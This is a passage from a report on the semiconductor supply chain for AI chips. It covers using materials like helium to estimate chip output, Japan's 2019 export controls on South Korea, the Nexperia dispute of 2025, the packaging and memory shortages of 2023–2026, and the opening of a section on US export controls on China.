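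Helium is no better for counting chips. None of it remains in the finished chip, which is why the Department of Energy left it out of an earlier assessment of critical materials, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade-law firm. To estimate production from helium purchases, an inspector would have to know how much gas each wafer takes and how much the fab recycles. Smith estimates that most leading fabs recover between 70 and 95 percent. A fab that recovers 70 percent buys 30 liters for every 100 it uses, and one that recovers 95 percent buys 5, so two fabs with identical output could differ sixfold in their purchases.

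The same problem affects comparisons over time. If a fab raised its helium recycling rate from 80 to 90 percent, its purchases would fall by half, and an inspector might conclude that it was making half as many chips. Filling or emptying its storage tanks would also distort the figures. Even a perfect estimate of wafers would not show how many carried AI chips.

Helium purchase records might offer a clue to an undeclared fab if they showed a large buyer with no known business that needs the gas. But helium has many legitimate buyers, including hospitals, welders and rocket companies, and brokers could hide the final customer. Several Chinese companies are also developing systems that recover up to 98 percent of the helium a fab uses, and a secret fab with such a system would need to buy very little.

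Neon and quartz have the same weaknesses. Fabs use neon to make nearly every kind of chip, and wafer makers use quartz crucibles before anyone has decided which chips to make on the wafers. Japanese photoresist and hydrogen fluoride are more specialized, but they are also used to make many products besides AI chips.

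## Japan's 2019 chemical controls and the Nexperia dispute of 2025

Governments have also interrupted chip supplies on purpose. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and a third chemical to South Korea. In 2025 China blocked exports from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips, and Nexperia's head office then stopped sending wafers to its main plant in China. Repairs can't end an export restriction, so the target has to give in, wait or find a substitute. If it finds one, the same threat will be weaker next time, which is why people often argue that using this kind of leverage reduces it.

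### Japan's license requirement

On July 1, 2019, Japan announced tighter controls on three chemicals sold to South Korea: photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (which fabs use to etch and clean wafers) and fluorinated polyimide (a material for smartphone displays). Exporters could previously cover many shipments with one bulk license. From July 4, they needed a license for each contract and had to report the end user and the product's specifications, according to *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024). Japan also removed South Korea from its "white list" of trusted destinations that August, according to CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control body.

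Japan's trade ministry said it had found "inappropriate cases" in South Korea's handling of these goods. The two countries were also in a dispute over wartime forced labor. In 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate victims, but Japan considered the matter settled by a 1965 treaty. According to the South China Morning Post, Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Yoshihide Suga, denied that the controls were retaliation but cited South Korea's failure to resolve the labor issue when explaining them.

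Japan made about 90 percent of the world's fluorinated polyimide and 70 percent of its etching gas, according to The Daily Star's *The high-tech trade dispute rooted in Japan’s wartime history*. South Korea's import records, which Makioka and Zhang used, give a different picture:

| Chemical | Japan's share of Korean imports, 2018 | Largest other source | Estimated change in Japan's exports to South Korea, third quarter of 2019 |
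|---|---:|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32% | China, 63% | −96.8% |
| Photoresist | 88% | United States, 7% | No clear change |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 21% | United States, 26% | No clear change |

The shares differ because customs categories are far broader than the products Japan controlled. The restricted photoresist was mainly the kind used in EUV machines, and it made up less than 1 percent of its customs category by weight. Japan could have stopped every shipment of it with little visible effect on the category's total. The lack of a clear change therefore does not show that EUV photoresist shipments continued.

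The fall in hydrogen fluoride sales is much easier to see. The Japan Times (2019) reported that Japan sold South Korea 479 tons in July, 83.7 percent less than in June. *Japan OKs 1st shipment of hydrogen fluoride to S. Korea* (Kim, 2019) reports that Japan approved the first shipment of the chemical under the new rules only at the end of August, after two approvals for photoresist.

Makioka and Zhang estimated the effect of the controls by comparing these exports with Japan's sales of the same chemical to other countries and of related chemicals to South Korea. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times for products and destinations that Japan had not restricted, and rarely found so large a drop. In an earlier version of the study, which they summarized in 2023, they estimated the drop at 87.9 percent.

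### How South Korea replaced the chemicals

Press estimates of Korean chipmakers' stocks of the chemicals ranged from about one to three months. Imports of Japanese photoresist jumped in July, which suggests that buyers rushed to add to their stocks. Japan took eight weeks to approve any hydrogen fluoride exports, so a chipmaker with one month's stock and no other supplier would have had to stop production. Neither Samsung nor SK Hynix is known to have done so.

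South Korea bought more hydrogen fluoride from the United States and Taiwan, and its total imports of the chemical barely changed relative to imports of other products. Korean companies also expanded production. Soulbrain doubled its planned output of the high-purity liquid, and SK Materials learned to make the high-purity gas, according to ETNews, a Korean technology newspaper. In August 2019 the government announced 7.8 trillion won (about $6 billion) of investment over seven years in strategic products, including the three chemicals.

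Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea were still far below their expected level in 2021. Some customers had clearly found other suppliers, but Japan still required individual licenses, so the paperwork may have caused part of the shortfall.

Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to the United States rose after the controls began, and Makioka and Zhang suggest that some of it may have been shipped on to South Korea. This would have been diversion, but national trade totals can't show whether it happened.

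South Korea turned to Belgium for photoresist. The value of these imports rose more than tenfold in the third quarter of 2019, almost entirely because the price per kilogram rose. Belgian photoresist had averaged $5.52 a kilogram in 2018, whereas EUV photoresist costs $3,500 to $4,400, so Korean buyers had evidently started to import EUV photoresist, the kind Japan had restricted. Samsung avoided Japan's export control by buying from a supplier that news reports named as RMQC, a joint venture between the Belgian research center IMEC and the Japanese company JSR. A control on exports from one country may therefore fail even when that country's companies dominate the market.

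In December 2019 Japan again allowed bulk licenses, valid for three years, for some photoresist sales. South Korea imported more photoresist and fluorinated polyimide from Japan in 2020 than in 2019, probably because its chip industry was growing, according to ETNews.

The effect on chip production was too small to identify with confidence. South Korea exported fewer chips in the last quarter of 2019, but demand for memory was falling anyway, and Makioka and Zhang call the result inconclusive. They also estimate that imports of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands fell by 98.6 percent in the third quarter, perhaps because chipmakers did not want machines they might lack the chemicals to run. An earlier version of their paper put the drop at 54.7 percent. A few expensive machines can dominate a quarter's imports, and memory makers often delay purchases in a slump, so the drop is weak evidence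 that the controls did harm.

The dispute ended in 2023. That March South Korea's government announced that a Korean foundation, rather than the Japanese companies, would compensate the forced-labor victims. Ten days later Japan agreed to end the controls on the three chemicals, and South Korea agreed to withdraw its complaint at the World Trade Organization. Japan put South Korea back on its white list in July.

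### Nexperia's European wafers and Chinese packaging

Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and other basic parts for almost every kind of electronic product. It ships more than 100 billion of them a year, and its 2024 revenue was $2.06 billion, or about two cents per part. Crellin (2025), in *China to exempt Nexperia chips from semiconductor export ban*, cites an estimate that Nexperia supplies 49 percent of the electronic components in Europe's car industry, probably measured by number of parts rather than by value. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020.

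In June 2025 US officials warned the Dutch government that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if Zhang Xuezheng, who also controlled Wingtech, stayed on as chief executive. The warning appears in court papers, according to Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). In September the United States extended its export restrictions on listed Chinese companies to their subsidiaries.

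On September 30 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952. The order let him block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia or Europe's supply, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). The government accused the chief executive, Zhang, of improperly transferring money, technology and other assets to a foreign entity. Separately, some Nexperia board members went to a court in Amsterdam, which suspended Zhang in October and put all but one of the company's shares under a trustee.

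China responded on October 4 by barring Nexperia's Chinese operations and their subcontractors from exporting certain finished parts, SemiMedia reported. This was a serious problem for the whole company because Nexperia made most of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, then shipped them to Asia to be cut into chips, packaged and tested. The European and Asian operations could not run without each other, according to a minister's letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications. Yicai Global reported in *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) that the plant in Dongguan, in southern China, handled about 70 percent of shipments.

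Nexperia's other plants, in Malaysia and the Philippines, could not suddenly take over more than twice their usual share of the packaging work, even though packaging a diode is far simpler than packaging an AI chip. Carmakers also had to test and approve any replacement part.

Honda reduced production in the United States and Canada on October 27 and stopped its Celaya plant in Mexico the next day, according to Tuoi Tre News. Chips that were already outside China had therefore lasted Honda a little over three weeks. According to SemiMedia, the company later estimated that the shortage would reduce its operating profit by 150 billion yen (about $1 billion) and its North American sales by 110,000 vehicles. Honda also lowered its worldwide sales forecast by 280,000 vehicles, which Bloomberg's *Honda Cuts Outlook on Global Chip Shortage, Gloomy EV Demand* (2025) attributed to both the shortage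 and weak demand in Asia. Volkswagen avoided shutdowns by buying from another supplier, according to Mexico Business News.

### Exemptions without wafers

After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in late October, China said it would consider exemptions for individual companies. It had approved some export licenses by November 6, and on November 9 it announced exemptions for chips with civilian uses, according to Reuters' *China grants exemptions to export curbs on Nexperia chips for civilian use* (2025). The United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries. On November 19 Karremans suspended the Dutch order and described China's measures as "a show of goodwill" in the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). The court's measures stayed in force because the minister had no power over them.

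Neither China's export control nor Japan's licensing would help much with counting AI chips. China exempted civilian use, which let it relieve the carmakers while keeping the control. But it would be almost impossible to check where 100 billion two-cent parts end up, so the exemption depends on what exporters and buyers declare. Japan's licenses also recorded the end user, but for a chemical that fabs use up long before anyone sells the finished chip.

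The exemptions also failed to restore normal supply. The Chinese managers had stopped recognizing the head office's authority, and on October 26 the head office stopped shipping wafers to Dongguan. It said the plant had not paid as agreed, according to Bits&Chips, a Dutch trade magazine. Dongguan could now export chips but was running out of wafers to make them from. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, responded to reports of new shortages at carmakers by demanding that the Dutch government revoke its order and help end the court case.

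### Two companies by late 2026

Each half of Nexperia then tried to replace the other. This was difficult for the Chinese half because, as TrendForce noted, most Chinese fabs made chips for low and medium voltages, and European makers of high-voltage chips, such as Infineon, had no spare capacity. The Chinese managers began looking for wafers in the last quarter of 2025. In March 2026 they announced small batches of transistors made on 300-millimeter wafers, which are larger than the ones Nexperia used in Europe. Trial production at higher volume followed in July and August.

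*Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state-owned China Daily, called this a remarkable turnaround and repeated the Chinese unit's statement that it had delivered over 40 billion chips in 11 months. At its earlier rate of about 70 billion a year, Dongguan would have shipped about 64 billion in that time, so the unit averaged roughly 60 percent of its earlier output. Output was probably below that average in the winter and above it by August. In September the unit's head still described the recovery as gradual, and expected the three main product lines to have a fully domestic supply chain by the end of the year.

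The European half added packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and hired outside manufacturers. Its revenue was $300.3 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Nexperia (2026), and $355.6 million in the second. Within nine months of China's ban, the part outside China had therefore reached 69 percent of the whole company's 2024 quarterly average of $515 million. Demand was strong, however, and higher prices can raise revenue even if a company sells no more chips. The company also recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025 after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026).

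The dispute over ownership has become harder to settle. In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of control, and in August the court froze 2.1 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, which it accuses of building a rival supply chain, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026).

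On November 11 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million. It also confirmed that the officials it had appointed could look for investors. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that, according to Wingtech, these officials had proposed a formal split, with Wingtech keeping the Chinese companies and a minority of the rest. The officials deny seeking to divide the company. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

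### Does leverage wear out?

The targets' progress in finding substitutes varied a great deal:

| What they lost | Substitute | Time needed | What they still lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese hydrogen fluoride | Korean, American and Taiwanese supply | Months | Little, judging by lower imports from Japan in 2021 |
| Japanese EUV photoresist | A Belgian plant partly owned by JSR | Under three months | A source independent of Japanese companies |
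| European wafers at Dongguan | Chinese 300-millimeter wafers | 5 months to small batches, 9 to 10 to larger trials | Domestic wafers for some products |
| Packaging at Dongguan | Malaysia, the Philippines and contractors | Nine months to reach 69% of earlier total revenue | Enough capacity to replace Dongguan fully |

The restrictions on hydrogen fluoride and European wafers both fit the claim that a supplier's leverage weakens the longer it restricts supply. In both cases the supplier kept up the restriction, and the customer built or found a replacement that it would probably keep. Nexperia's head office lost the most, because it had denied wafers to a plant it could not control, and within a year that plant was becoming a competitor.

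Photoresist fits the claim less well. Japan relaxed its rules within six months, and South Korea then bought more photoresist from Japan than before. A short restriction may give customers too little reason to pay for a second source, especially when the product is hard to make. Fluorinated polyimide does not test the claim, because trade in it barely changed.

China's pressure also arguably worked, since a government may be willing to use up its leverage to get what it wants. The Dutch minister suspended the order 46 days after China's ban, and the Dutch government linked the decision to the return of supplies. The United States temporarily suspended its rule on subsidiaries. Carmakers had lost far more than the missing chips were worth, and nobody could have replaced the Dongguan plant in 46 days.

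This is good evidence that China's ban mattered, though the American concession was part of a wider trade deal that also covered tariffs and rare-earth metals. But China did not get the main thing it wanted, because Wingtech still had no control over Nexperia's head office a year later. Wingtech's shares had also lost more than 70 percent of their value in 2026, and the company had gone from a profit to a loss.

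The case that Japan succeeded is weaker. South Korea's 2023 plan spared Japanese companies from paying compensation, much as Japan had wanted. But the plan came almost four years after the controls began, from a new president who wanted better relations with Japan. If the shortage of chemicals had made South Korea concede, it would more likely have done so in the autumn of 2019, before its companies had found other suppliers.

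The difference in timing comes from how long stocks lasted and how long substitutes took to arrange. Honda ran short of chips after about three weeks, while Nexperia's replacement packaging was still incomplete after nine months, so China had ample time to bargain. In South Korea, stocks, new suppliers and Japan's first licenses overlapped, so chipmakers were hardly ever without the chemicals.

Once a government has made such a threat, its target can prepare for the next one by holding more stock and paying to develop a second source. China has stockpiled chipmaking machines and memory. Developing a second source takes much longer for some products than for others. Nexperia's customers could expect new packaging lines for simple chips within a year or two, but ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, so the Dutch government could keep its leverage even after using it for many years.

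## The shortages of packaging and memory for AI chips since 2023

The shortage of AI chips that began in 2023 happened because demand grew faster than suppliers could add capacity, not because of a fire, earthquake or export ban. An accident shows only how much supply depends on the plant it damages, whereas in a long shortage every plant keeps running and the scarcest input limits production.

Each AI chip needs a set amount of logic, memory and packaging, and more of one can't make up for a lack of another:

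**AI chips made = the smallest of (chips the logic dies allow, chips the memory allows, chips the packaging allows)**

Suppose in one quarter there are enough logic dies for 2 million chips, enough memory for 1.4 million and enough packaging for 1 million. Factories can finish only 1 million chips. If packaging plants double their capacity, output rises by only 40 percent, because memory now runs out first. Something like this happened in 2025.

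### Packaging first, then memory

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of each input went to four US chip designers: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The calculation for each input is roughly:

**Designers' share = (chips made × input used per chip, including waste) ÷ world supply of the input**

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips mostly from company revenue, adjusting for unsold stock and for the weeks between making a part and selling the chip. To estimate the supply of logic, it divided TSMC's revenue from 3- and 5-nanometer wafers by a likely price per wafer, then added about a tenth for other manufacturers. For HBM, it used the market's size in dollars, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI used industry analysts' estimates of 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of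 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025.

That is nearly a fivefold increase in two years, but until early 2025 the four designers still used almost all of it:

| Quarter | Share of CoWoS | Share of HBM |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 84% | 97% |

A share near 100 percent could mean that an input was holding back production, or just that nobody else wanted it. But TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said repeatedly that CoWoS was sold out, and the memory makers later said the same about HBM.

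Memory became scarce partly because each new chip needed more of it. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and its B300 has 288, so making the same number of B300s takes 3.6 times as much memory. Nvidia's share of the world's HBM rose from 46 percent in 2024 to 69 percent in 2025. The four designers' share also rose because US export controls largely removed Chinese buyers from the market after December 2024.

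HBM's share of the four designers' component costs rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, according to Epoch AI, while packaging's share fell from 19 to 15 percent. But an input's share of cost is a poor guide to whether it limits production. Packaging was the tightest input in late 2024, when it made up less than a fifth of component costs.

The annual estimates are more reliable than the quarterly ones. The 97 percent for HBM, for example, may be slightly too high, because it relies on Nvidia's inventory at the end of January 2026, and some of those chips probably used memory from that month. Outside analysts arrived at similar totals. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated 187,000. They differed more on Google's use in 2025, which JP Morgan put at 96,000 wafers and Epoch AI at 81,000. Analysts may also share sources,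 which would make their agreement weaker evidence that the estimates are right.

Epoch AI's shares aren't an independent check on the number of AI chips, because Epoch starts with estimated chip sales and works back to the components. A count based on factory records would have to start with the components and work out the number of chips from them.

### Why the estimates for packaging differ

Epoch AI earlier estimated that the four designers took over 90 percent of both CoWoS and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic wafers. When it introduced its more detailed explorer in May 2026, it put their share of CoWoS at roughly 80 to 85 percent for the last three quarters of 2025, after TSMC had added capacity. The explorer's figure for the whole year, including the very tight first quarter, is about 87 percent.

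Most of the remaining difference seems to come from the estimate of supply. Chips sold in 2025 went through packaging about eight weeks earlier, so the first estimate counted capacity from roughly November 2024 to October 2025. Because TSMC was expanding quickly, the total for that period was lower, at 580,000 to 625,000 wafers, compared with about 640,000 for calendar year 2025. The explorer's figures imply that the four designers used about 560,000 wafers, or 87 percent of the calendar-year total and 90 to 97 percent of the total for the earlier period.

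The estimates for logic differ for the same reason. The explorer's method attributes about 380,000 wafers to the designers in 2025, or 10 percent of that year's supply of 3.8 million. The earlier estimate was based on a supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million, of which 380,000 would be 11 to 12 percent.

### The shortages at the end of 2026

Leading-edge wafers ran short next. In November 2025 Wei said that TSMC's advanced capacity was about three times short of what its major customers planned to use, Tom's Hardware reported. Those plans were not firm orders, and customers may have exaggerated them, as buyers did in the 2021 shortage. But TSMC then spent heavily to catch up. According to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), it was adding three 3-nanometer fabs, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, and converting 5-nanometer machines to make 3-nanometer chips.

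In October TSMC announced another 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, due to start volume production in the first half of 2028, and said its second Arizona fab would start in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still large and he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow (Zheng, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

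Meanwhile, packaging had become scarce again. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, found all three in short supply in September. Epoch AI estimates CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026 at 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month, while AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which draws on a Taiwanese news site, puts it at 130,000. By these estimates, TSMC had increased capacity by about 40 to 85 percent in a year without meeting demand. In October it was reportedly considering a price increase of up to 20 percent (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). At packaging's share of costs in late 2025, a 20 percent increase would make an AI chip's components only about 3 percent more expensive, so it would hardly discourage buyers.

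Memory supply had not caught up with demand either. In May Epoch AI expected the HBM shortage to last through 2027. All three suppliers had effectively sold out, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and the EUV machines to equip them. Two months later Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory maker's 86 percent gross margin, compared with TSMC's 67.7 percent. The bottleneck had moved from packaging to memory in 2025, but by late 2026 wafers, packaging and probably memory were all short at once, so more of any one of them would have added few chips.

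Chipmaking machines then became a limit on expansion. In July TSMC's chief financial officer said the company did not foresee any bottlenecks to its plans. By December Wei was blaming a shortage of machines for the lack of spare wafers, according to *'Remember his face'* (Shilov, 2026). Both statements could be true, because customers kept raising their orders in between. But TSMC also decides how many machines to order and when, so the shortage may not be entirely its suppliers' fault.

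Packaging machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). After a fire in 2021, Renesas secured most of its replacement machines within about a month. If a packaging plant had burned down in 2026, its owner would probably have had to wait much longer, unless suppliers took machines from other customers' orders.

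### Which inputs reveal AI chips

Chipmakers use HBM and CoWoS almost entirely for AI chips, but they make phone and computer processors from the same kind of wafers as AI chips. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometer wafers in 2025 than all four AI chip designers combined. This shared capacity made logic easier to obtain during the early shortage, because AI chip designers could outbid phone companies for it. The designers could have doubled their use of logic with only another tenth of the world's advanced wafers, but doubling their use of packaging would have required new plants.

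It also makes AI chips harder to observe from outside at the logic stage than at the packaging stage. If an inspector in 2025 had misclassified 2 percent of the world's advanced wafers as phone chips when they were AI chips, the count would have missed AI chips equivalent to about a fifth of the four designers' production. The same mistake with 2 percent of CoWoS wafers would have missed only about 2 percent. TSMC knows which design is on every wafer, so the difference matters most to outsiders who can't see its records, or who suspect that someone has mislabeled an order.

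Even CoWoS and HBM supply is an imperfect measure of AI chip production, because the part that the four designers did not use includes chips for companies that Epoch AI does not track, such as Meta and Microsoft, as well as unused capacity and estimation errors. Component estimates may still help regulators. Epoch AI's *Data on AI chip components* notes that US licensing policy for Nvidia's H200 requires evidence that exports to China will not reduce the capacity available to American customers.

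AI chips are taking a larger share of the most advanced wafers. AMD's MI350 and Google's TPU v7 already use a 3-nanometer process, and Nvidia's Rubin chips are moving to it. Epoch AI estimates that the world produced about 1.4 million 3-nanometer wafers in 2025. If the four designers' 380,000 wafers had all been 3-nanometer, they would have made up 27 percent of that supply, and twice as many would have made up more than half. The actual share will depend on how fast TSMC adds capacity, but as phone companies' share shrinks, AI chip designers will find it harder to get more wafers by outbidding them.

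A larger AI share would also make 3-nanometer production a better indicator of AI chip production. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing brought in 68 percent of TSMC's revenue and smartphones 21 percent. But high-performance computing includes ordinary server processors and networking chips. Wei said that AI agents were increasing demand for server processors and that TSMC was working with customers to balance the supply of wafers between them and AI chips. To count AI chips, an inspector would still need to know which design was on each wafer.

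TSMC also tries to find out where its chips go. Wei told analysts that he believed each customer's forecast but that "all the truth together is not a truth," because the combined forecasts were too high. TSMC was therefore checking the buildings, locations and racks of AI data centers to make sure that its chips would not sit in storage. In 2021 it knew little about its customers' customers, but by 2026 it was collecting, for commercial reasons, some of the information that an AI chip register would need. It might not share this information, since it withheld customer data from the US government in 2021.

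### Glass cloth and build-up film

The substrate under an AI chip has a stiff core of resin and woven glass cloth, with thin layers of wiring above and below. Manufacturers build these layers by pressing an insulating film onto the core, drilling tiny holes in it with a laser, plating it with copper and repeating the process. Most advanced substrates use a film from the Japanese food company Ajinomoto, so the industry calls them ABF substrates, after Ajinomoto Build-up Film.

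AI chips need an unusual kind of glass because their packages get hot. Silicon expands very little when heated, and if the substrate expands much more, the package bends and its connections can crack. This is a bigger problem for AI chips because their packages are large. A package twice as wide and twice as long also needs four times the substrate area. *The ABF substrate data center roadmap* (Uko, 2026) describes both a supply problem and a technical one as packages grow.

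Nittobo, another Japanese company, makes the leading low-expansion cloth, called T-Glass. A competitor must get the glass recipe right, melt the glass, draw it into very fine fibers, weave these into extremely thin cloth, and then get customers to approve the result. DIGITIMES's *AI驅動高階玻纖布需求 帶動台日業者擴產與第二梯隊供應商布局* (2026) gives these steps as the reason so few companies supply low-expansion cloth. Taiwan Glass, Nan Ya and other Taiwanese firms are expanding into high-end cloth, but their new capacity will help only after they raise their yields and pass customers' tests.

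In June, Wang (2026), in *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens*, reported that Nittobo and Taiwan Glass, the two largest suppliers of high-end cloth, were both short of capacity and that the shortage would last through 2027. Nittobo has since decided to invest another 20 billion yen (about $127 million). It plans to raise T-Glass capacity to 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029, according to Li (2026), in *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*. The furnaces that make the glass yarn are the slowest part of an expansion, as Sean (2026) explains in *What Does Nittobo Do?*

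Nittobo's plan would increase its supply of cloth by about 38 percent a year. TSMC's packaging capacity will grow by about 55 percent a year from the end of 2025 to the end of 2028 if it reaches the reported 260,000 CoWoS wafers a month. The comparison is rough because other products also use the cloth and other companies also make it. If both plans succeed, packaging capacity will grow faster than the main supplier's cloth supply, and AI chips could run short of cloth unless they take it from other products or Taiwanese suppliers fill the gap.

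Nittobo's extra investment is only about 0.2 percent of the $60 billion to $64 billion that TSMC planned to spend in 2026 alone, so a shortage of capital is unlikely to explain the slow growth. Nittobo may be wary of building furnaces for a boom that could end, but new suppliers also need time, not just money, to learn the process and win approval.

Finished substrates are scarce as well. Wang (2026) expected pressure on supply through 2028 in *AI demand pushes global ABF substrate market into shortage*, with higher costs, delays and uneven access to advanced processors. Wu (2026) reported in *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment* that the bottleneck was moving to equipment by September, although Li still found the T-Glass shortage deepening in November. Prices also rose for more ordinary parts. Chen (2026) reported in *Beyond GPUs* that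 an AI server needs three to ten times as many capacitors as a traditional one, and that Murata, the largest maker of ceramic capacitors, planned to raise some prices by 10 to 40 percent from July.

These reports show that the materials were scarce but don't estimate how many AI chips were lost as a result. AI chipmakers can probably get more than their usual share, much as they did with helium. Substrates, circuit boards, power parts and other minor components made up only about a tenth of an AI chip's component cost in late 2025, so chipmakers can afford to pay far more for cloth. But paying more can't get them cloth that doesn't exist. The two largest suppliers already can't meet demand, so the output lost in a long stoppage at Nittobo would be very hard to replace.

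### How long it takes to replace CoWoS

Three years of shortage gave AI chip designers a strong reason to look for alternatives to CoWoS. The best known is Intel's EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge). Intel embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate to connect neighboring dies, instead of putting all the dies on one large silicon interposer. This uses less silicon and avoids some of the difficulty of making very large interposers. A newer version, EMIB-T, also carries power and signals vertically through the bridges.

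Intel has used EMIB in its own products since the late 2010s, and Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) calls it a proven commercial platform. The analysis sees an opportunity for Intel because CoWoS is expensive and short of capacity, but finds that TSMC still leads in high-volume manufacturing and works with established memory standards. Intel's success would depend on delivering on time, managing heat and winning over customers or a major memory maker.

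Yield is another obstacle because a failed package usually wastes the memory and logic dies inside it. A rival has to match the yield reported in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). At a 98 percent yield, a packager needs about 102 sets of components to make 100 working chips. At 90 percent, it needs 111, which takes about 9 percent more HBM for the same output. While HBM is scarce, a cheaper packaging process with a lower yield could therefore reduce the number of AI chips the industry makes.

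Customers with smaller packages also have more choice of supplier. Wei said in October that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, and that he did not think any other company could do this, though he was promoting his own product. TSMC's shortage was pushing some orders to UMC and the packaging company Amkor, according to AsiaAI.FYI.

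Wei also said that he welcomed EMIB-T. TSMC stands to benefit from it, because the company earns most of its money from wafers and can sell more of them if Intel packages the dies. His statement shows that a designer can change packagers without changing fabs. Wei estimates that changing fabs takes about five years, including the time to learn the new process, test designs and prepare capacity. Changing only the packager should be quicker, although the designer still has to adapt the chip's connections and test the finished package for heat and reliability.

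Replacing most of TSMC's CoWoS output would probably take several years, although small orders can move sooner. The shortage does not show exactly how long it would take. Many customers may have preferred to wait because TSMC was expanding its own capacity so quickly, and they would accept a worse alternative if its plants closed. But they have had plenty of money and years to prepare, and TSMC's packaging was still limiting their growth in mid-2026. After a disaster, all of them would also want the same rival plants and packaging machines at once.

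AI chips that switched to EMIB would still need HBM from the same three companies. They would also still need advanced build-up film and low-expansion glass, because EMIB puts the bridges inside the substrate. An AI chip designer that used both TSMC and Intel could survive the loss of either company's packaging plants but could still have to stop production if Nittobo's glass furnaces failed.

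## US export controls on China since 2022

On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of the most capable AI chips and of the machines that make them. It has since tightened the rules in 2023, 2024 and 2026, and loosened some of them. Governments caused this shortage on purpose, as in the Nexperia dispute, but these controls have lasted far longer and cover machines, logic dies, memory and finished chips.

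Unlike an earthquake, a new export control usually comes with months of warning through leaks and talks with allies, and some rules take effect only weeks after publication. Chinese companies used that time to buy ahead of the restrictions.

*Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists three aims: to keep advanced AI chips from China, to stop China from obtaining or making alternatives, and to protect American companies' revenue by allowing sales of weaker products. The third aim conflicts with the other two, and the limit on finished chips has moved several times. Nvidia designed weaker chips to stay within the 2022 limits. The 2023 rules restricted those chips too, so Nvidia designed the H20, which was weaker still. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it again within months, and in December 2025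 agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200 under license.

Most of the bans are formally license requirements with a "presumption of denial." They reach foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US law to goods made abroad with US technology. In 2020 the United States used the rule to stop TSMC, which relied on US machines, from making chips designed by the Chinese electronics company Huawei. The December 2024 version can cover any chipmaking machine that contains a single chip made with US equipment, which includes nearly every such machine. It exempts exports from Japan and the Netherlands as long as those countries have equivalent controls. According to CSIS, Washington does not expect Chinese companies in China to comply. The rule constrains companies in the United States and allied countries, which risk heavy penalties.

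### Machines

The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. In October 2022 the United States also barred American machines from Chinese fabs that make advanced logic or memory chips. Japan and the Netherlands added limits in 2023, including on ASML's better deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to more types of equipment, including machines that make the vertical connections through HBM stacks.

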